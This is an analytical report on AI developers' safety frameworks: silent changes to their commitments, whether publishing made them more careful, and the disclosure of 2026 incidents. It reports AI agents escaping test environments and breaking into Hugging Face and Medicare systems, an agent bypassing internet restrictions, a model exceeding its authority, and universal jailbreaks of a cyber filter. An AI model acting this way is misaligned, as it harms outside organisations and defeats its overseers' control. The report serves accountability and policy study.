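Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish all the answers. If a company disclosed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, rivals could infer that it had made a breakthrough and perhaps speed up their own work. A detailed description of the monitoring could help a model or an attacker evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. This seems sensible, though it leaves the public dependent on officials who may not have the expertise to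 ask follow-up questions.

Published test results may also describe a period after the risk from internal use began. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had explained how its external tests related to internal use. OpenAI said its external testing ended only after a period of broad internal use. The other companies may have done the same or better, but their documents don't show which.

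### When promises change without notice

To hold a developer to its promises, outsiders also need to know when those promises change between versions of a document. Someone who read a framework last year and relies on the developer's own summary of the new version may think a commitment still exists when the developer has dropped it.

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, together with the changelogs, announcements and other accounts in which the developers explained their revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and the study traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

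A commitment is any statement in which the developer says that it will or may do something. For each one in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. A change was *material* if it affected at least one of six things:

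- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who must act;
- how binding it is, for example "will" or "may";
- how much the developer will disclose;
- what happens as a consequence.

Zhu then counted the change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or the group it belonged to, but not how the commitment had changed. It was silent if the account mentioned neither.

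Meta weakened a commitment in its 2026 revision and disclosed this in its changelog. It had said in its old framework that it would not release a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, but the new one allows release with sufficient safeguards. Microsoft only partly disclosed a change to its own framework. It wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence", but not that it had gone from discussing improvements to the framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve.

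Zhu calculates the *silent revision rate* in two ways. If *A* is the number of announced changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number of silent ones, then

strict rate = (*P* + *S*) ÷ (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* ÷ (*A* + *P* + *S*).

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. It fully announces four, partly announces three and doesn't mention three. The strict rate is the share of changes a reader could not properly identify from the developer's account, which is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate is the share a reader would have no reason to look for, which is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

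### Most changes were hard to identify

The real figures are close to those in the illustration. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed, and these contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
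| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

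xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. These revisions have no rate and are left out of the overall figure, which makes it look better than it would if every unexplained change counted as silent.

Longer explanations did not clearly help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was loosening its commitments, but it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was only 358 words and had the lowest strict rate of the eight. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to do better, but with only eight revisions this is only a hint.

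Comparing whole sections gives lower rates of unannounced changes, because a section counts as announced if the developer announced any change in it. By that measure, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%. These rates are more relevant to someone deciding which parts of a framework to reread, while the main figures matter more to someone who relies on a particular promise.

A *redline*, which marks every insertion and deletion, solves most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu left those five revisions out of the main figures because their redlines show every change. To check, he traced one of them in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision left two of those changes partly or wholly unexplained. But a redline also marks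 minor edits such as corrected commas, so readers still have to work out which changes matter.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of its framework, still labelled version 1.1, so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

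### Weaker promises were harder to spot

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Developers weakened, removed or moved the commitment in 230 of these (75%). The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so no single company explains the result.

The 75% figure doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, the share of changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment falls to about 48%. The count also treats all commitments as equally important. A developer that dropped a promise to pause training and added two promises to hold meetings would have more commitments than before, but few people would call its framework stronger.

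Weakened commitments were also harder to identify from the developers' accounts. By the strict measure, 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, though in some it was tiny or based on only a few cases. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, strengthened only four existing commitments.

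By the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears, with 33% against 30%. Developers were about equally likely to leave weakened and strengthened commitments out of their accounts entirely, but when they did mention a weakened commitment, they more often didn't say how it had changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. One old definition gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a substantial acceleration, but the new version gave no figure.

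Zhu does not conclude that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply describe a revision by its main themes. Either way, an overseer who trusts the changelog will tend to think the framework is stronger than it is.

### What OpenAI's changelog left out

OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 ends with a numbered list of twelve changes, which is more than most developers provide. But Zhu counted 42 material changes, and the list and OpenAI's announcement together fully identified 18 of them.

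One of the unannounced changes directly affected overseers. In the Beta version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that outsiders could test them more thoroughly. Version 2 has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Zhu quotes the old wording and reports that neither the list of changes nor the announcement mentions external or government access. A researcher who relied on the list would have thought that OpenAI's promise of access still stood.

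Another unannounced change is in a footnote. Version 2 says that if a model is below the "High" capability threshold, models derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This covers smaller models trained to imitate it, copies given further training, and copies compressed to use less computing power. The rule may be reasonable for many of these, but further training can give a model new skills, so an overseer would want to know about the change.

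OpenAI did announce one of its most controversial changes, a weaker commitment on safeguards. Item 11 on the list says that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. The omissions don't show that OpenAI tested less or gave outsiders less access in practice.

The case also shows how much judgement the coding requires. Zhu first classified the unannounced change to the access commitment as a removal, then reclassified it as a weakening because the clause on third-party evaluation partly replaces the commitment.

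### How reliable are the silent revision figures?

Zhu used a model from Anthropic's Claude family to do much of the first round of coding, in which the commitments were traced. He checked 244 of the 710 results individually and accepted the rest after examining a sample of 45, in which he changed one. He then ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 results where any run differed from his coding. No second person coded the documents independently. Zhu had also devised the rules and the hypothesis, so he could have unintentionally resolved doubtful cases in favour of the hypothesis.

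Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 results as a further check. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models' agreement with the final coding was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced".

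The models may also share blind spots, since they all come from Anthropic, whose own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that this affected the results, but an independent human coder would be a better check than another version of Claude. Zhu has released the documents, rules and coding, so someone else could do that check.

After the re-examination, the strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. It is therefore fairly safe to say that readers can't properly identify most material changes from developers' accounts, but much less certain how many changes the accounts omit altogether.

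It is also unclear whether 64% is unusual, because nobody has measured silent revision in other industries' documents, such as airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies.

### The law asks for reasons, not a list of changes

New disclosure laws have not yet solved this problem. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed. A company can probably satisfy both with a few general sentences. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of improvement.

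Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change between versions and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take them little work, since they have both versions and know what they meant to change. It would also be easy to enforce, because anyone with both versions could look for omissions.

Until then, overseers have to compare the versions themselves. The EU's AI Office can do so for every company that has signed the Code, because it receives the full text of each update. The public can do so only if someone has kept the old versions. Zhu had to retrieve 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not obtain three earlier versions of a compliance framework that Anthropic had withdrawn from its website. The only account of what changed from those versions is Anthropic's own changelog.

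## Have AI developers become more careful because they publish?

Nobody has yet shown that publishing safety reports makes AI developers more careful. Since 2025 developers have added safeguards, halted training and shelved a model, but the largest of these changes came soon after security incidents. Critics also accuse several developers of breaking their published promises, and Anthropic has dropped its best-known one. Reporting may still have had some effect, but these cases involve only a handful of companies, and too much else was happening to them to isolate that effect.

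### What would count as evidence

To show that reporting has made a developer more careful, we would need evidence of three things. First, the developer changed its conduct, not just its documents. Second, the timing of the change fits with reporting as the cause. If a developer acts once it expects people to read its reports, reporting may be the reason, but if it acts a few weeks after its own software has attacked another company, the attack is a more likely reason. Third, developers or models with no duty to report changed less over the same period.

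None of the cases below comes with a comparison of that kind. The table grades them on the other two conditions.

| Case | Did conduct change? | Does the timing point to reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fill in model cards for imaginary projects | Not measured | Yes |
| Companies publish system cards late or not at all, 2025 | Not shown | No |
| OpenAI adds safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | Partly |
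| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Not shown | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model, August to September 2026 | Yes | Weakly, because incidents fit better |

### Does filling in a model card make developers think?

Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues hoped that filling in a model card would itself make developers think. In the first version of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), they gave the card a section on ethical considerations and argued that thinking these through was worthwhile even when it produced no precise solution.

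*Using model cards for ethical reflection* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how developers use the cards to think about ethical issues. Participants imagined they were responsible for a model that dealt with either loan applications or university admissions. They considered a range of issues but recorded only some in their cards. Unlike participants in earlier studies, they were reluctant to let the model make decisions entirely by itself.

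A developer may therefore have thought harder than its card suggests. But the study can't show that the card caused the thinking, because the imaginary task or the conversation with the researchers could have prompted it. The study is also small, and a later paper on the same question, *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024), relied on only eight interviews. The participants had no real model to fix and no manager waiting to launch one.

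Research on real model cards gives little reason to expect a large effect. Bhat and Coursey (2023) found that few teams had adopted model cards, and that most of those that used the name failed to provide documentation that would support scrutiny. Concrete measurements of ethical issues were among the weakest parts, and a team that writes almost nothing there probably hasn't learned much from the exercise. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) tested a prototype on twenty analysts, who were reading a card rather than writing one, and concluded that documentation can start people thinking about ethics but can't replace that thinking.

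A better test would be to randomly assign real development teams to draft their card before or after settling the design, then count the faults each group finds and fixes. The psychological experiments on accountability suggest the early drafters would find more, because they would not yet have a decision to defend.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

In 2025 several developers released models before publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an editorial in the AI policy publication Transformer. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one in August, after safety researchers at rival companies had criticised xAI.

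A safety report that arrives weeks after a model's release is not much use to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. Google may still have kept its 2023 promise to the White House to report on significant new models, as some people argued, because it hadn't said when it would publish.

The late reports are poor evidence of how careful developers are. As Transformer pointed out, for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for dangerous capabilities. One developer might run all its tests before a release, while another might run its first test only after journalists complain. If both publish a report a month after release, outsiders can't tell that public criticism made the second developer more careful.

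Criticism may have helped make developers publish their reports more promptly. In February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week it released the model, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. But two releases are too few to show a trend, and by then SB 53 required large developers to publish a report by the time they released a frontier model, so the law explains the timing at least as well as criticism does.

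Another episode that February shows how a developer can publish a report for every named model and still leave a gap in its reporting. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies. She reports that on 12 February Google updated "Deep Think", a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to evaluate updates that brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

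When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

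The spokesperson's answer implies that Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, not because someone asked. If so, this is not a good example of scrutiny changing conduct, because the questions only produced a fuller account of tests that Google said it had already done. Google had faced similar complaints the previous year. In September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil society groups were worried about Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models, which they thought did not meet its commitments on testing and transparency.

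### Faults that OpenAI found before a release

If a developer's staff found a fault while preparing a report and fixed it before release, reporting would clearly have made the developer more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists several faults that testers found in a coding model and what OpenAI did about each.

OpenAI did fix one of these problems. Its earlier coding models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered a user's changes to the same files. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting changes, rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone, and created a new test to check the result. This was careful work, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to writing the system card. The company would have had a commercial reason to fix the problem even without publishing a safety report, because customers would abandon a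 coding tool that deleted their work.

The other faults were in a filter that decides whether an exchange about hacking is too dangerous to continue. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it in two campaigns. In the first, they looked for *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that consistently get dangerous answers. They submitted 21 attempts. Six worked on all six sample requests, and another 14 on at least four. In the second campaign, OpenAI's experts confirmed 132 cases in which the filter wrongly let something through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

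OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks its testers had found were no reason to delay the release, so it went ahead and promised to fix the gaps later. It argued that the filter was only one layer of protection and that it would also monitor accounts and suspend dangerous users. This may have been a reasonable decision. Readers learned a great deal about the safeguards' serious faults because OpenAI published them in unusual detail, but the public record contains no sign that having to disclose them made OpenAI wait.

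The card also contains the best evidence in favour of published frameworks. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "High" level for cyberattack skills in its Preparedness Framework. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and treated the model as High. It then applied its safeguards for that level, including the filter, enforcement against individual accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier features. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised in the framework not to release a High model before putting safeguards in place.

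OpenAI's framework worked as it should, because the company wrote down a threshold and applied extra protections when its model appeared to cross it, even though it was unsure that the model had. It is unclear whether publishing the framework mattered. OpenAI might have applied the same protections under a confidential framework, since criminals using its model to attack banks would have done the company a lot of damage. SB 53 can't have been the original reason for the tests, because OpenAI had been developing and publishing its cyber tests since at least April 2025, months before the governor signed the law.

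### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The same release led to the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not followed its framework. Nolan (2026) reported the claim on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

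OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against criminals misusing a model and also against a highly capable model that itself misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI needed both kinds once it had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and that the company didn't appear to have put the second kind in place.

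OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. It had added a note to the system card calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledging that readers could think any High model used inside the company needed these safeguards. It wrote that it had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

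The dispute is about what the framework required and what the model could do. OpenAI's position on the wording is weak. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the text didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that two other close readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release, but it announced its narrower reading in the card for the model that depended on that reading.

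OpenAI's case on the model's abilities isn't much stronger. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in benchmarks of autonomous work. The card also reports that American government testers found GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes the substitute tests look like a weak basis for ruling out autonomy, although working on an assigned task for that long is not the same as evading a company's controls.

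OpenAI disclosed that it monitored the models its staff used internally but reviewed their activity only afterwards, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm. It wrote that this fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would require, and that it was speeding up its work on monitoring, safeguards and tests of autonomy.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month, the office was building up an AI oversight programme and told OpenAI it was still watching how the company kept its products safe, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview with Attorney General Rob Bonta.

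Bonta did take public action against OpenAI, but over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. His announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

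On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and had alarming gaps in its monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

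The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is discouraging evidence on whether publishing makes developers more careful. OpenAI had published a promise that the law made binding, and critics found a passage that seemed to forbid what the company did. The only remedy OpenAI announced for that passage was to rewrite it to match the company's narrower reading. Promising less may not always protect a company, though, because a court could still penalise OpenAI in the lawsuit for misleading assurances.

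### Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was for years the most demanding of the published frameworks. Its core was a set of commitments that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would have the matching safeguards in place or pause development. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026.

Gallagher collects the reasons given by two leading figures at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff concluded a model was dangerous, the company might have to stop while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky doesn't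 believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

Kaplan's explanation suggests that a company will keep a published promise only while doing so doesn't hurt its business too much. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns, so even a company founded to promote safety would drop such commitments when they became inconvenient. SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's change, since the law requires only that a developer publish and justify changes of this kind.

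Karnofsky's account is more troubling because it suggests that the promise did affect people's work, but unhelpfully. Developers have more reason to avoid finding a danger when the consequences of finding it are stricter, so a developer that has published a promise to pause may be less willing to test thoroughly than one that has made no promise. This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, though not a reason to abandon thresholds.

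Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework builds on practices it had followed for years. Gallagher's reading is not neutral, since the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. But if she is right, making frameworks enforceable led the most safety-minded developer to write a second, weaker one.

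None of this shows that Anthropic became less careful, because it may test and protect its models as thoroughly as before. In August 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). At that time, no published promise to pause development obliged it to do this.

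xAI provides a more direct example of a published limit that didn't hold. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. It is possible that the limit led xAI to make the model more honest, or to train it until it passed the test, but a single score can't show which, and it may simply be a coincidence. xAI broke or reinterpreted its limit before SB 53 took effect, when the worst consequence was bad publicity.

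### OpenAI's pauses followed incidents

In August and September 2026, OpenAI changed its conduct more than any other developer has so far. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyberattack skills in its framework. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Eleven days later it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

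On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that by the end of the month OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

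These decisions delayed products and must have been expensive, so they are strong evidence that OpenAI became more careful. Its published framework may deserve some credit, because it requires certain safeguards to be in place before the company can continue developing a Critical model. On 25 July Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the head of the Midas Project, who both thought that a model involved in the Hugging Face attack had met the definition of Critical. Calvin asked publicly whether OpenAI planned to put the safeguards in place before going further. Two weeks later, OpenAI paused work that lacked stricter controls. Outsiders had read the company's promise, noticed that it applied and pressed the company to keep it, as publication is supposed to let them do.

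But the attack came only two weeks before those comments, and it would have alarmed any company. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its safeguards and isolating its test environments in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. Neither company took comparable steps in the first half of the year, when SB 53 was already in force but no such attack had become public.

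The legal duty to report incidents is an especially unlikely explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The law may have had an indirect influence, since OpenAI knew that state officials were watching it. By September, a formal investigation had given the company another reason to be cautious.

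The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain by a single incident, because OpenAI's own tests revealed the problem. Reporting could plausibly have contributed, since OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments to release the model in California, and a system card describing an agent that exceeds its authority would have looked bad that autumn. But OpenAI had just had several agents escape, which gave it ample reason to hold back another unreliable model even without any duty to publish.

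Internal records could show whether reporting influenced the decision to shelve the model. It played some part if managers first discussed what they would have to write in the system card, but probably didn't if they discussed only the risk of another attack. California's lawsuit might eventually reveal such records, since courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

### A study around the start of SB 53

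Researchers could get stronger evidence than these cases provide by comparing models that SB 53 covers with models it doesn't, before and after 1 January 2026. Studies of mines and factories have used this method, called difference-in-differences. The hardest part would be finding outcomes that measure conduct and don't depend on what developers choose to publish.

| Outcome | Source of the data | Main weakness |
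|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden requests that get past a model's safeguards in its first week | Independent testers, using the same requests for every model | Older versions may no longer be available |
| Days that outside evaluators have with a model before its release | The evaluators' own records | Longer access may still be shallow |
| Releases that a developer delays or restricts after a bad test result | Developers, former employees, court documents | Outsiders hear mainly about the delays that companies announce |

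The first outcome is the most useful because testers can measure it without the developer's help, much as researchers measured salt in rivers near fracking wells. The second needs more careful measurement because SB 53 requires large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so system cards may say more about evaluators even if developers give them no more access than before. Using evaluators' own records would avoid this problem.

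No comparison group is ideal. One option is models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, which SB 53 exempts. Comparing covered and exempt models from the same company accounts for changes that affect the whole company, such as a new chief executive. But a company that improves its testing because of the law will probably use the better tests on its exempt models too, which would hide part of the law's effect. Exempt models from other companies avoid this problem, but those companies are often smaller and may have been improving at a different pace anyway. A sensible study would use both groups and check whether the results are similar.

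The cleanest period for studying behaviour after SB 53 is short, covering only the first half of 2026. Developers knew from 29 September 2025 that the law was coming and may have prepared early, so the last three months of 2025 belong to neither the period before it nor the period after. The July 2026 attack then changed the covered developers' behaviour for reasons unrelated to the law. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over similar incidents (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). SB 53 targets large developers of this kind, so a careless study that included the autumn would credit the law with any precautions they took because of the lawsuits.

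Most of the large developers were already following the EU Code when SB 53 took effect, so the study would measure SB 53's additional effect, which may be smaller than the effect it would have had alone.

Growing capabilities could make SB 53 appear to have an effect when it has none. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, came out five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI added safeguards because of that classification, and might have added them on the same day without the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time evaluators get with a covered model has risen from 10 days to 16, and with an exempt model from 4 days to 6. The law's apparent effect is (16 − 10) − (6 − 4) = 4 days. But if developers give evaluators 8 extra days with any High model, and the share of High models among the covered ones has risen from none to half, this alone adds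 8 × 0.5 = 4 days. The law would then have had no effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability, which is difficult when nearly all of the most capable models are covered.

There are also very few developers to compare. Suppose the study has three covered companies and three exempt ones. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are covered, so even if every covered company improved more than every exempt one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. With five in each group, chance would produce it only one time in 252, so the result would be much more convincing. Testing more models from the same few companies would help less than it seems, because each company develops its models with the same staff and policies.

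Someone has to run the same set of requests on each important model in the week it comes out, even if the analysis comes later, because developers withdraw old models and update their filters without keeping the earlier versions available. Researchers can still run these requests on downloadable models released before 2026.

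## Did reporting bring the AI security incidents of 2026 to light?

Reporting mostly did not bring the incidents to light. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. As far as the public record shows, no report required by an AI law revealed any of this. The public learned of the year's incidents from a victim, the developers' own announcements, the press, a prime minister and a lawsuit. The best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, may not have been reportable under California's SB 53.

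Incidents are a demanding test of legibility, because a developer has most reason to keep quiet when its own precautions have failed.

### Who told whom, and when

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority heard | When the public heard | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic's own announcement |
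| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | May | About 26 May | No notice known | In full on 26 August | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September | September | Prime minister's statement |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service | 26 June to 5 July | First alert 27 June, extent clearer on 5 July | No notice known | In full on 26 August | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
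| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's announcement |

Most of the dates for OpenAI come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The dates for the incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from SBS News's *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's earliest incident to April. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, Meta on 5 August and Google after a press report.

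Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already told law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

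The California Attorney General writes in his complaint against OpenAI that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's report, an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

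### How voluntary were the disclosures?

The law probably did not require OpenAI to make its announcement, but by then OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would have disclosed an attack that the victim had missed.

The Medicare case might show what happens when a victim does not raise the alarm. Twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the report to the Australian government. It is unclear when OpenAI found out, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both.

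Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, but it came nine days after OpenAI's, when every developer had a reason to search its own records and announce any bad news before someone else did. Google's disclosure is the clearest example of one made under pressure from the press.

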